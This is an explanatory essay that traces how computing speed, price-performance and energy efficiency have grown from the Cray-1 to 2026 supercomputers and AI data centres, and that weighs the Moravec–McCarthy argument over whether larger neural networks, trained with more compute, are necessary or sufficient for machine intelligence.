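# Computing speed since the 1970s and the argument that larger neural networks bring intelligence

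## The argument and the terms it uses

Computers have become roughly ten billion times faster since the mid-1970s, though the figure varies widely depending on which machines are compared. Over the same period, artificial neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples by adjusting a large set of numbers, grew from small research projects into the basis of today's leading AI systems. Many people connect the two developments. The milder version of their argument is that fast computers made large networks possible, and that machines could not have become intelligent without large networks. The strong version is that a large enough network is sufficient for intelligence.

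People were arguing about an earlier version of this claim long before anyone could build such networks. In May 1976 Hans Moravec, who worked on computer vision at Stanford, wrote an essay called *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*. Moravec (1976) compared the computers in AI laboratories with animal nervous systems, found the computers about a million times too weak, and gave that gap as a reason for the field's disappointing progress.

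Moravec drew an analogy with the history of flight. Birds, bats and insects showed that flight was possible well before anyone built an aeroplane, as animals show that intelligence is possible. Langley's steam-powered aircraft struggled because it had too little power for its weight. "With enough power anything will fly," Moravec wrote, so engineers should get something clumsy into the air and refine the aerodynamics afterwards. He thought that AI researchers were doing the reverse. They were looking for methods that needed little computation, with no evidence that any existed, when there were already "known brute force solutions to most AI problems" but no machine to run them on. He attributed this partly to snobbery, because influential people in the field wanted AI to resemble theoretical physics. He wondered where space travel would be if Goddard and von Braun had looked for the universal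 laws of rocket construction before building a rocket.

Moravec's adviser, John McCarthy, was one of the founders of AI research and held roughly the view Moravec was attacking. He replied within weeks in a short memo, *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (McCarthy, 1976). He saw no guarantee that existing ideas would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power of the day, a thousand times more than Moravec was asking for. He also thought that existing computers could achieve human-level intelligence, and perhaps human-level vision, if someone programmed them well enough. But he added that the shortest path to AI might well include Moravec's million-fold increase.

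### Necessary, sufficient or just helpful

McCarthy's three remarks are consistent. A condition is sufficient if it brings intelligence whenever it is present, and McCarthy's remark about a billion-fold increase was a denial that speed is sufficient. A condition is necessary if intelligence cannot occur without it, and he denied that speed is necessary when he said that existing machines might be enough. Speed can still be helpful, just as a car helps a person get to the next town, although the person could walk and must know where the town is.

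A fast computer does nothing without a program, so the claim that speed is sufficient has to mean speed plus methods that people already have. Much of the dispute was over which methods they had. McCarthy called the sentence about known brute force solutions "simply false", but Moravec kept it word for word in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978).

"Necessary" is ambiguous in a similar way. McCarthy's claim was about what a computer of 1976 could run, while much of Moravec's essay is about what researchers could find. Faster machines would let them compare competing schemes by experiment and use compilers that needed more computing time but saved human labor. Both men may have been right, since a slow computer might be able to run an intelligent program that nobody would ever write without years of experiments on a fast one.

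Moravec and McCarthy continued to disagree for three decades. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalled McCarthy's position that intelligence would require existing computers plus some theoretical breakthroughs, jokingly "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". In slides from the same year, McCarthy (2004) wrote that more of the same, whether another factor of 1,000 in speed or bigger neural nets, would not be enough, though he expected neural nets to work eventually if they took a more general approach. McCarthy (2007), in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, still held that the computers of thirty years earlier had been fast enough "if only we knew how to program them".

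Moravec conceded more, and stopped well short of saying that computing power is enough. Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, asked him whether AI researchers' fields were short of computing or short of knowledge. Moravec replied that computer power was "the pacing factor", but that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers received an enormous machine overnight. In his example, if a thousand researchers have ordinary workstations and the cost of computing halves every year, the hardware for full AI arrives in year 20. If all but ten are fired and the money is spent on supercomputers, it arrives in year 14. But he did not believe that ten people could get through enough trial and error in that time.

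### McCarthy's waiting test

McCarthy's memo also contains a test. If a program works and is only too slow, its author can prove it by waiting.

The numbers came from Moravec himself, who had estimated that a PDP-10, the standard computer in AI laboratories, needed 160 seconds to apply one simple operation, such as subtracting the local average brightness, to an image of a million pixels. He had also estimated that the visual cortex was about a thousand such operations deep. Fully processing one image should then take 1,000 × 160 = 160,000 seconds, or a little under two days, and McCarthy noted that Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. The KL-10, a newer model, would take 32,000 seconds, or about nine hours, so if brute force solved vision, Moravec could demonstrate it by running the program overnight.

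This test is hard to get around for a program that someone has already written. Moravec estimated how many operations vision takes, which is not the same as knowing which operations it takes. The test is much weaker against programs that have to learn, such as neural networks.

### Networks, training and the units of computing

An artificial neural network consists of layers of simple units loosely inspired by brain cells. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each one by a weight (the strength of that connection), adds the results and a number called a bias, and applies a fixed function to the total to produce its output. The weights and biases are the network's parameters, and the number of parameters, written N, is the network's size. Even a modest layer of 1,000 units, each with 1,000 inputs, has a million weights and a thousand biases.

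Training sets the network's parameters. The network produces an output for an example, a number called the loss measures how wrong the output was, and a procedure called gradient descent adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the loss. Training may go through all the examples up to several hundred times, according to *The Rise of Low Precision Floating Point* (2026). For language models, people count the training data, written D, in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the loss that matters is the average prediction error on text the network has not seen. Inference is the use of the network after training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a person asking an AI system to plan a trip.

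A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. *Purin* (2026), a paper on a biology-inspired network, counts a multiplication followed by an addition as two FLOP. For a layer with $n_i$ inputs and $n_o$ outputs, *Failure Tolerant Phase-Only Indoor Positioning via Deep Learning* (2025) gives a total of $n_o(2n_i - 1)$ FLOP, or about $2n_o n_i$. The layer of 1,000 units above therefore takes about two million FLOP each time it runs.

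FLOP is an amount, like kilometers, and FLOP/s is a speed, like kilometers per hour. A job of 10^18 FLOP takes a million seconds, about twelve days, on a machine that sustains 10^12 FLOP/s, and about seventeen minutes on a machine a thousand times faster. People also use the word "compute" for a rate of calculation and for the chips that do the calculating. The two amounts that matter most are training compute, written C, which is the total FLOP used to train a network, and inference compute, which is the FLOP used to run it.

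Moravec measured computer speed in MIPS, millions of machine instructions per second, and put the computers of AI laboratories in the 1970s at about one. An instruction is not a floating-point operation, so MIPS converts to FLOP/s only roughly, and Anders Sandberg complained in the 1998 commentary that the unit was very sensitive to the benchmark and the type of processor. Speed also depends on precision, the number of bits a machine uses for each number. A chip performs more operations per second at 16 bits than at 64. Neural networks tolerate low precision well; *The Rise of Low Precision Floating Point* includes a toy network that makes no errors at 4 bits. A buyer may care less about speed than about price-performance, the speed that one dollar of hardware buys.

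In these terms, McCarthy's test relies on the fact that a slow machine with enough memory eventually performs the same number of FLOP as a fast one. This works for inference, where one image takes nine hours. But if a network had to learn to see from a million images, one pass through them at that speed would take about a thousand years, before counting the extra work of adjusting the parameters. (The nine hours rest on Moravec's guess about human vision, so the thousand years are only an illustration.) A computer that could run the finished network overnight can therefore be far too slow to train it, and a researcher who really did lack speed could not prove it by waiting for the training to finish.

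### Four premises

Moravec's essay was about processing power in general. He was not even much of an advocate for artificial neural networks: in 1998 he thought that more specialized ways of organizing control and learning looked far better for robots. The present-day argument puts networks between speed and intelligence, and it has four premises:

1. Computers have become vastly faster.
2. Faster computers allow larger networks.
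3. Intelligence needs a large network.
4. A large enough network is intelligent.

Almost no conclusion needs all four premises. Premises 1 and 2 are enough to show that the growth in speed made today's large networks possible, provided premise 2 means that such networks were impossible on slow computers, not just more expensive. Adding premise 3 implies that intelligent machines could not have been built without fast computers, but leaves open whether they will now arrive. The forecast that more speed will bring intelligence rests on premises 1, 2 and 4. It does not need premise 3, because if a large enough network is intelligent, it makes no difference whether a small, clever program could have been intelligent too.

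McCarthy's memo gives a reason to doubt premise 3 that does not depend on the state of computers. Moravec had observed that all modern animals of more than a few cells have nerve nets. McCarthy called it a fallacy to use this as an argument for neural nets in machines, because evolution cannot reach every design that an engineer can, though he allowed that he might have misread Moravec's point. So brains can show at most that a large network is one way to be intelligent, not that it is the only way.

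Premise 4 is false if taken literally, because a network with random parameters does nothing useful at any size. Its defenders mean a large network that has had enough training on enough data, by methods that exist or nearly exist. They are usually thinking of scale, meaning network size, training data and training compute together. *"Not Enough Stuff" arguments in AI*, a web page that collects claims of this type, has separate entries for faster machines, bigger networks, more data and more time, and a person can believe one of these claims without the others. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from additional training after the main run and from extra computing at the time of use, rather than from larger size alone. This trend is a problem for the view that progress comes only from network size, and less of a problem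 for the view that it comes from computing.

Premise 4 also can't be tested as written, because it doesn't specify how large "enough" is. If a network fails, a defender can always reply that it was too small. The premise becomes testable once somebody commits to a size, or predicts from small networks how a larger one will perform. Scaling laws attempt this kind of prediction with formulas, fitted to measurements, that give the loss from network size, data or compute. A further argument is needed to connect the predicted loss to intelligence.

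### What counts as intelligence

Intelligence can be defined as competence at a wide range of tasks, including new ones. This excludes a chess computer, which does only one task, and a program that has merely stored the answers, which would fail at new tasks. The definition is close to McCarthy's, "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world", and like his it allows for degrees. McCarthy refused to treat "is this machine intelligent?" as a yes-or-no question and was willing to call some programs "somewhat intelligent".

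Whether a machine counts as intelligent can depend on the definition used. McCarthy thought that when a program needs a lot of computation to do as well as people, its designers have not understood the mechanisms that the task requires. He described chess programs as substituting computation for understanding. Someone whose definition of intelligence requires efficient mechanisms will not count a program that succeeds by brute force as intelligent, however well it performs, and no increase in scale alone could change that.

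The standard for intelligence also matters, and raising it affects the premises differently. Moravec put a bee's neuron count at about a million and called its behavior fast and interesting but stereotyped. If that behavior counts as intelligence, premise 3 is hard to defend unless a million neurons is "large". If only human-level performance across the board counts, premise 3 becomes more plausible, but premise 4 becomes a much stronger claim, and a network that is superb at mathematics and poor at everything else would not be enough to establish it.

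## How much faster computers have become since the 1970s

Everyone in this debate agrees that computers have become vastly faster. The figure of ten billion comes from comparing the fastest scientific computer of 1976 with the fastest of 2026, both working at 64-bit precision. Energy efficiency has improved by a factor of roughly fifty million. Speed per dollar has increased by a factor of between a few hundred million and ten billion, depending mostly on the precision used.

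### From the Cray-1 to LineShine

Cray Research shipped its first Cray-1 to Los Alamos National Laboratory in 1976, and the National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) received another in 1977. *CRI Cray-1A S/N 3*, NCAR's history of its machine, gives the specifications. The clock ticked every 12.5 nanoseconds, or 80 million times a second. The processor could complete two floating-point operations per tick by chaining additions and multiplications together, so its peak speed was 160 million FLOP/s.

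LineShine, a machine in Shenzhen, came first in both 2026 editions of the TOP500, a ranking of supercomputers published every June and November. TOP500 (2026) lists its peak speed as 2.736 × 10^18 FLOP/s, or 2.736 exaflop/s, and its measured speed as 2.198 exaflop/s. Peak speed is the most operations per second the machine could perform, with every arithmetic unit working on every clock tick. The measured speed comes from Linpack, a benchmark in which the machine solves a huge system of linear equations in 64-bit arithmetic.

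Peak against peak, LineShine is 1.7 × 10^10 times as fast as the Cray-1. That is 34 doublings in fifty years, or one about every 18 months. Very little of it came from a faster clock. LineShine runs at 1.55 GHz, only 19 times the Cray's 80 MHz, and the remaining factor of nearly a billion consists of operations done in parallel. According to the supercomputing specialist Lockwood, each core (an independent processing unit) of LineShine's LX2 processors does 128 operations per tick, 64 times as many as the Cray, and the machine has 13,789,440 cores:

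$$\frac{2.736 \times 10^{18}}{1.6 \times 10^{8}} \approx 19.4 \times 64 \times 13{,}789{,}440$$

So a single core is about 1,240 times as fast as a whole Cray-1. A calculation in which each step needs the result of the previous one gains almost nothing from the other 13.8 million cores, and its speed-up may be closer to the 19-fold increase in clock speed. Neural networks benefit much more from the extra cores. In a layer of 1,000 units with 1,000 inputs each, the million multiplications do not depend on one another, so a machine can do as many at once as its hardware allows.

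LineShine is also faster because it has many more processors. Each of its 45,360 processors runs at 60.3 trillion FLOP/s, about 377,000 times as fast as the Cray-1. The remaining factor of 45,360 comes from the number of processors.

The 18-month average hides a lot of variation. The Yale economist William Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, gives the measured speed of the TOP500's leader as 59.7 billion FLOP/s in June 1993 and 280,600 billion in November 2006. TOP500 (2020) had the Japanese machine Fugaku in first place in November 2020, and its measured speed is 442 × 10^15 FLOP/s. On these figures the top speed doubled about every 24 months between the Cray-1 and 1993, every 13 months from then to 2006, every 16 months from 2006 to 2020, and every 29 months between Fugaku and LineShine. (The 24 months compare a peak speed with a measured one, so the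 true pace was a little faster.)

Memory has grown less than speed. NCAR's Cray-1A held a million 64-bit words, or 8 megabytes. The Computer History Museum's *Cray-1A* page lists 32 megabytes for the same model, but 8 is the right figure for the original machine. The larger figure most likely belongs to the later Cray-1S, which Cray Research sold with up to four million words (32 megabytes). The computer scientist Jack Dongarra's (2026) technical report on LineShine lists 32 gigabytes of very fast memory and 256 gigabytes of ordinary memory for each processor. The whole machine has about 13 million gigabytes, which is 1.6 billion times as much as the Cray. That increase is about a tenth of the increase in speed.

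Getting data to the processors also limits speed. On HPCG, a benchmark that is closer to data-heavy scientific work than to raw arithmetic, LineShine reaches 22 × 10^15 FLOP/s. This is the highest score on the list, but it is less than 1% of LineShine's peak.

### Moore's law and Dennard scaling

Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, observed in 1965 that the number of transistors in a given area of chip had doubled every year, and he expected this to continue. A decade later he lowered the forecast. Nordhaus gives the revised rate as a doubling every 18 months, while the economists Diane Coyle and Lucy Hampton chart Moore's law as a doubling every two years. Over fifty years, the faster rate would multiply the number of transistors by about ten billion and the slower rate by about 34 million.

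Moore's law is about the number of transistors on a chip, and speed can grow faster or slower than that number. Nordhaus found that computing power grew 18% a year faster than Moore's law between 1982 and 2001. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, found that the performance of ordinary processors (CPUs) has grown more slowly than Moore's law throughout the period since the late 1990s, even if the law is taken to mean doubling every two years.

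What turned extra transistors into extra speed for so long was Dennard scaling, which takes its name from the IBM engineer Robert Dennard. A switching transistor uses power of roughly

$$P = CV^2f$$

where $C$ is its capacitance (how much charge it stores per volt), $V$ is the voltage and $f$ is how often it switches. Suppose that engineers shrink every dimension to 0.7 of its old length. The capacitance falls to 0.7, the engineers can lower the voltage to 0.7, and the smaller transistor can switch 1/0.7 times as often. Its power falls to 0.7 × 0.49 / 0.7 = 0.49 of the old value. It also covers 0.49 of the old area, so the chip gives off no more heat per square millimeter than before. The engineers get twice as many transistors and a clock that is 40% faster, for the same power.

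This stopped working around 2004, because transistors leak too much current when the voltage gets very low. If $V$ stays fixed, the same shrink leaves the power of each transistor at 0.7 / 0.7 = 1 times its old value but halves its area, so the chip gives off twice as much heat per square millimeter. Chipmakers could still fit in more transistors but could no longer run them all faster without overheating the chip.

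Clock rates rose rapidly until the mid-2000s. In Nordhaus's data, the median was 8 million ticks a second in the 1980s, 182 million in the 1990s and 1.8 billion in 2000–2006. He also mentions a desktop processor on sale in late 2005 that ran at 3 GHz. The world's fastest supercomputer now runs at about half that clock rate. Since the mid-2000s, nearly all of the gain in computing speed has come from doing work in parallel, first by putting several cores on a chip and then by using chips with a completely different design.

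### Graphics chips and low precision

Graphics processing units, or GPUs, began as chips for rendering video, which requires doing the same simple arithmetic for many pixels. Training a neural network is also mostly simple arithmetic in bulk, and people have used GPUs for it since around 2010, according to Coyle and Hampton. Google then designed its own chips, tensor processing units or TPUs, for the matrix calculations of machine learning. Many supercomputers also use GPUs or similar accelerators. Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown as AI data centers* (2026) counts 291 such machines on the November 2026 list, 58% of the total. LineShine, however, uses only CPUs.

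Parallel chips gain further speed from low-precision numbers, which have fewer bits and so need less storage and circuitry. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, notes that AI developers have been moving to shorter number formats on chips optimized for them. The LX2 does 60.3 trillion FLOP/s at 64 bits, 120.6 trillion at 32 and 241.2 trillion at 16, so each halving of the precision doubles the speed.

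AI chips gain much more than that. Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026) describes Lux, a new machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory with over 4,000 AMD GPUs. It can do 3.17 × 10^17 FLOP/s at 64 bits, 2 × 10^19 at 8 bits and 4 × 10^19 at 4 bits. Lux is therefore two billion times as fast as the Cray-1 at 64 bits and 250 billion times as fast at 4 bits. The larger figure isn't a fair comparison for most purposes, since a 4-bit number can take only 16 values and would be useless in one of NCAR's climate models.

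HPL-MxP, a benchmark related to Linpack, measures a machine's speed when it is allowed to do part of the work at low precision. In the TOP500 results of June 2026, LineShine scored 3.6 times its ordinary Linpack speed. Frontier, El Capitan and Aurora, which are American machines with accelerators, scored 8.4, 9.2 and 11.5 times theirs. The largest gain on the list was 24.4 times.

### What a dollar buys

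NCAR paid $8.86 million for its Cray-1A, including nearly $1 million for disks, so each 1977 dollar bought 18 FLOP/s. US consumer prices have risen a little more than fivefold since then, which makes that about 3.4 FLOP/s per 2025 dollar.

Nvidia's H100 is a GPU that became the standard chip for AI. Epoch AI prices it at $26,000 in 2025, and its performance figures imply a peak of about 10^15 FLOP/s at 16 bits. That is nearly 40 billion FLOP/s per dollar, about 11 billion times the Cray's figure.

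A GPU of this type is much slower at 64 bits, the precision the Cray used. The mixed-precision results above suggest that the three American machines are around ten times slower at 64 bits. Lux's chips are about thirty times slower at 64 bits than at 16, if their speed doubles between 16 bits and 8 as it does on the LX2. If the H100 slows by a factor of between ten and thirty, its advantage over the Cray falls from 11 billion to roughly 400 million to 1.1 billion. The 16-bit ratio is the relevant one for measuring how much faster computers run neural networks, and the 64-bit ratio is the relevant one for weather forecasting.

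Both ratios somewhat overstate the GPU's advantage. The Cray's price covered a complete computer, while the GPU's $26,000 covers only a chip that needs a server around it. Supercomputers have also tended to be expensive for the speed they deliver. Nordhaus calculated that Blue Horizon, an IBM supercomputer with a list price of $50 million in 2002, cost about 34 times as much per FLOP/s as a Dell personal computer of 2004. So part of the apparent progress since the Cray reflects the move from hand-wired machines to mass-produced chips.

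A long series covering many machines avoids the accidents of picking two. Nordhaus assembled one from 253 devices, going back to mechanical calculators and people with pencils. He set manual arithmetic equal to one: a person who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in 80 seconds has one unit of computing power. For machines he linked together several measures, from addition times to modern benchmark suites. One of them was a formula by Moravec:

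$$\text{power} = \frac{6 + \log_2(\text{memory}) + \text{word length}/2}{(7 \times \text{addition time} + \text{multiplication time})/8}$$

The numerator is the information, in bits, that a typical instruction delivers, and the denominator is the average time per operation when there are seven additions for every multiplication. Nordhaus calculated cost by spreading the price of each machine over its working life and adding estimated operating costs. He assumed 10% real interest, 10% depreciation a year and 2,000 hours of use a year.

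Linking different measures over more than a century could easily introduce drift, so Nordhaus tested for it. His colleague Ray Fair had a 1.7 GHz Dell perform a trillion additions, which took 315 seconds, and 100 billion multiplications, which took 60 seconds. Based on these times, Moravec's formula rated the Dell 4.7 × 10^11 times as powerful as a person. The linked index gave 4.1 × 10^11, which is very close for a series this long.

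Nordhaus found that the real cost of computing fell by about 19% a year from 1975 to 1985, 52% a year over the next decade and 46% a year from then until 2006. (His tables give logarithmic rates, which look larger.) Together, these declines made computing about 12 million times cheaper in 2006 than in 1975. Much of the progress came as cheaper computers, so the speed of the median machine rose far less, by about 11,000 times between the 1970s and 2000–2006. The fastest supercomputer in 2006 was nearly two million times as fast as the Cray-1.

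Even in a long series, the measured gain depends on the unit. *Trends in the cost of computing* (AI Impacts, 2015), a review of such series, reports that Anders Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom found a tenfold gain every 5.6 years in MIPS per dollar, but only every 7.7 years in FLOP/s per dollar. If both rates had held for fifty years, the total gains would be about 850 million-fold in MIPS per dollar and three million-fold in FLOP/s per dollar.

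### Whether progress has slowed

Coyle and Hampton took up where Nordhaus stopped and followed CPUs to 2022. They used the SPEC benchmarks, a standard set of tests drawn from real applications, and matched the scores with the prices of the chips. Averaged over four types of score, the cost of a unit of performance fell by about 36% a year from 2000 to 2005, by 19% a year from 2005 to 2015, and by only 3% a year from 2015 to 2022. (The paper gives these as 19.5, 9.0 and 1.4, which are base-10 logarithms and easy to misread as percentages.)

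The average of 3% combines two kinds of performance whose costs followed different trends. SPEC "rate" scores count how many tasks a chip completes in a given time, so extra cores raise them. The cost of this kind of performance kept falling by 9 to 11% a year after 2015. "Speed" scores measure how quickly the chip finishes one task, and for floating-point work the cost of this kind of performance rose by about 15% a year. Coyle and Hampton suggest that growing demand for good floating-point performance, from AI among other uses, may have pushed up prices, and that the pandemic may have made this worse.

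Progress in GPUs slowed less. On the same scale, Coyle and Hampton's results show the cost of GPU computing falling by about 28% a year before 2015 and 17% a year afterwards. The slowdown in computing as a whole therefore depends on how much of it people do on GPUs, and the two economists had no good data on that. Their combined index falls by 4% a year after 2015 if GPUs made up 5% of use by 2022, and by 17% if GPUs made up half. For neural networks, half is the closer assumption, and if anything too low.

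Epoch AI has a more recent series that covers only AI chips. For each quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, it divides the total computing performance of newly purchased chips by what buyers spent on them, in constant 2025 dollars. A trend fitted to the 12 quarters shows performance per dollar growing by 49% a year (with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%), which means it doubles every 1.7 years.

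Epoch measures performance by multiplying each chip's peak operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that does 10^15 FLOP/s at 16 bits and 2 × 10^15 at 8 bits gets the same score at both. This keeps the move to shorter numbers from inflating the trend, but the 49% figure therefore leaves out the extra doubling in speed that a developer gains by switching from 16 bits to 8.

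I would not put much weight on the exact rate.

Price-performance grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation of chips. A trend fitted to twelve quarters with one big jump is uncertain, and comparing just the first and last quarters gives growth of 40% a year. The performance figures are also peaks from specification sheets, and real programs can run far slower.

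Prices are another difficulty. Epoch uses one representative price for most chips, but for Google's and Amazon's it uses what the companies pay their manufacturing partners, which is lower than a market price would be. At the end of 2024, Google's TPU v6e delivered about 18 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's H20. That gap equals about seven years of progress at 49% a year, although some of it comes from the difference in how Epoch prices the two chips.

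Epoch's rate is well above Coyle and Hampton's for GPUs, which amounts to about 21% more performance per dollar each year. The recent jump can't fully explain the gap, because the rate is also high over a longer period. Nvidia's GB300 offers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as its P100 of 2016, which over nine years is again about 49% a year. The two series cover different chips, and Coyle and Hampton measured GPUs at 32 bits, while Epoch uses AI chips' best performance. Coyle and Hampton noted that GPU trends looked similar at different precisions, so the choice of chips may matter more. There is good evidence of a slowdown in CPUs, but not in the chips that neural networks use.

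### What a watt buys

The Cray-1A drew 115 kilowatts and delivered about 1,400 FLOP/s per watt. LineShine draws 42.2 megawatts and delivers about 65 billion FLOP/s per watt at peak, which makes it 47 million times as efficient. Efficiency has therefore doubled roughly every two years. The most efficient machine in the June 2026 ranking, KAIROS in Toulouse, reached a measured 73 billion FLOP/s per watt.

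The rest of LineShine's speed advantage comes from using 367 times as much electricity as the Cray. If LineShine were only as efficient as the Cray, it would need about 2 × 10^15 watts, several hundred times the world's electricity supply.

Koomey's law, named after the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey, describes the long-run growth in computing per unit of energy. Comparing two machines cannot show whether this growth was steady, but the formula for a transistor's power gives a reason to expect a slowdown. Each switch uses energy of about $CV^2$, where $C$ is capacitance and $V$ is voltage. Under Dennard scaling, shrinking a transistor's dimensions to 0.7 of their old size cut both capacitance and voltage to 0.7, so the energy per switch fell to 0.7 × 0.49 = 0.34 of its old value. If the voltage stays fixed, the same shrink cuts the energy only to 0.7.

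The table puts the main machines side by side.

| Machine | Year | Speed (FLOP/s) | Precision | Price | Power | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cray-1A | 1977 | 1.6 × 10^8 peak | 64-bit | $8.86 million | 115 kW | NCAR |
| TOP500 leader | 1993 | 6.0 × 10^10 measured | 64-bit | – | – | Nordhaus |
| Blue Horizon | 2002 | 1.7 × 10^12 | 64-bit | $50 million | – | Nordhaus |
| Blue Gene/L | 2006 | 2.8 × 10^14 measured | 64-bit | – | – | Nordhaus |
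| Fugaku | 2020 | 4.4 × 10^17 measured | 64-bit | – | 29.9 MW | TOP500 |
| H100 (one chip) | 2025 price | about 10^15 peak | 16-bit | $26,000 | – | Epoch AI |
| Lux | 2026 | 3.2 × 10^17 peak | 64-bit | – | – | Tom's Hardware |
| Lux | 2026 | 4 × 10^19 peak | 4-bit | – | – | Tom's Hardware |
| LineShine | 2026 | 2.7 × 10^18 peak | 64-bit | – | 42.2 MW | TOP500 |

### Hardware outside the TOP500

In November 2026, TOP500 counted 27 new systems on its list, the fewest since the ranking began in 1993. A year earlier there were 45, according to The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* (2025). The top ten did not change, and the combined speed of all 500 machines rose by just 4.4% in six months, to 19.57 exaflop/s.

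ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) reports that the organizers blame a shortage of parts rather than a lack of technical progress. They say the companies building AI data centers are buying so much memory and other components that everyone else struggles to get them. This plausibly explains the latest drop, but the ranking had been slowing for much longer. The November 2020 list, published two years before ChatGPT, also had a record low number of new entries for its time. The Next Platform's *The Calm Before The Exascale Storm* dates the start of the slowdown to 2008 and attributes it to the end of Dennard scaling.

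The ranking has never been complete, because owners choose whether to submit a result, and some national laboratories in China do not. It now leaves out more computing capacity than it used to. Tom's Hardware, citing Epoch AI, puts the world's installed AI computing capacity at more than 15 million H100s, or about 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP/s at 16 bits. Divided by thirty to allow for the difference in precision, that is still about 25 times the combined speed of the 500 machines on the list.

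## How computing speed limits the size of a network

Training a network ten times larger takes about a hundred times as much computing, because the larger network also needs about ten times as much training data. Computing speed has increased ten-billion-fold since 1976, so a training run of the same length can now handle a network about 100,000 times larger. Developers have built even larger networks by using lower-precision arithmetic and bigger budgets.

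### The cost of training

Running a network takes about 2 FLOP per weight, as in the layer of 1,000 units that needed two million. For a language model with N weights, the forward pass, which computes the network's output, therefore takes about 2N FLOP per token.

Training adds a backward pass, which starts from the loss and works back to the first layer. Gradient descent needs to know how much the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. To find out, the computer multiplies the input that the weight received by an error signal from the unit the weight feeds into, and adds up the results over all the tokens. This costs another 2 FLOP per weight. The layer below needs error signals too, and the computer gets them by multiplying the existing signals by the weights and adding, for 2 FLOP more. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*,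 write the same thing in matrices. If the forward pass computes $C = AB$, the backward pass computes

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial C}B^{\top}, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial B} = A^{\top}\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial C}$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss. Each of these takes as many operations as the original multiplication.

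The total is 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so training on D tokens costs

$$C \approx 6ND$$

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) uses this estimate, and *CWM* (2025), a paper on a language model for programming, derives it in the same way. Adjusting the weights adds little computation because it happens only once per large batch of tokens.

The formula leaves out attention, the step in which a language model compares each token with the earlier ones in its context. In a standard design, attention increases the computation by a fraction of about $n_{ctx}/(12\,d_{model})$, where $n_{ctx}$ is the length of the context in tokens and $d_{model}$ is the width of the network. OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has a context of 2,048 tokens and a width of 12,288, so attention adds 1.4%. With a context of a million tokens, attention in the same network would take nearly seven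 times as much computation as everything else.

### The square-root rule

A developer with a fixed amount of compute can train a large network on little data or a small one on a lot. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) defines the best size as the one that gives the lowest loss for the compute. A common rule of thumb, from experiments that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022, is about 20 tokens per parameter. Setting D = 20N gives

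$$C \approx 6N \times 20N = 120N^2, \qquad N \approx \sqrt{C/120}$$

So a hundred times more compute buys a network ten times larger, trained on ten times more data.

This rule minimizes only the computation used in training. Running the finished network takes 2N FLOP per token, so once users have put three times as many tokens through it as it was trained on, running it has taken as much computation as training did (2N × 3D = 6ND). A company with many users can save money by training a smaller network on more data than the rule suggests. The formula therefore estimates the size of network a computer could train, and real networks may be smaller.

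### From the Cray-1 to Colossus 2

A Cray-1 running at its peak speed of 160 million FLOP/s performs about 4 × 10^14 FLOP in a month. By the square-root rule, this is enough to train a language model with about 1.9 million parameters.

SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis is the largest known AI data center. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that Colossus 2 has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s, or about 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s at 16 bits. A month at that speed is enough to train a network with 5.7 trillion parameters, three million times as many as a month on the Cray-1 would allow.

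| Hardware, running for 30 days at peak | Speed (FLOP/s) | Compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cray-1 (64-bit) | 1.6 × 10^8 | 4.1 × 10^14 | 1.9 million | 37 million |
| One H100 (16-bit) | about 10^15 | 2.6 × 10^21 | 4.6 billion | 93 billion |
| LineShine (64-bit) | 2.7 × 10^18 | 7.1 × 10^24 | 240 billion | 4.9 trillion |
| Colossus 2 (16-bit) | about 1.5 × 10^21 | 3.9 × 10^27 | 5.7 trillion | 114 trillion |

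A single H100 is over six million times as fast as a Cray-1, but it allows a network only 2,500 times as large, because network size grows with the square root of computing speed. Using 1.5 million H100s instead of one provides the other factor of about 1,200.

OpenAI used roughly 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP to train GPT-3, a network with 175 billion parameters, on about 300 billion tokens. A Cray-1 at peak speed would need about 60 million years to do that much arithmetic, while Colossus 2 could do it in three and a half minutes.

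Could a government with unlimited funds have trained GPT-3 in 1977 by buying more Crays? To finish in a month, it would have needed about 750 million of them. At the price NCAR paid, they would have cost around $35 quadrillion in today's money, or some 300 times the world's yearly economic output. They would also have drawn about 25 times the world's present electricity supply. Mass production would have made the machines cheaper, but they would still have needed the electricity. So for a network of GPT-3's size and the training method OpenAI used, premise 2 holds in its strong form: such a network was impossible in the 1970s, not just more expensive. (GPT-3 was also larger than it should have been. It trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter, and by the 20-token rule OpenAI should have spent the same compute on a network of about 51 billion parameters.)

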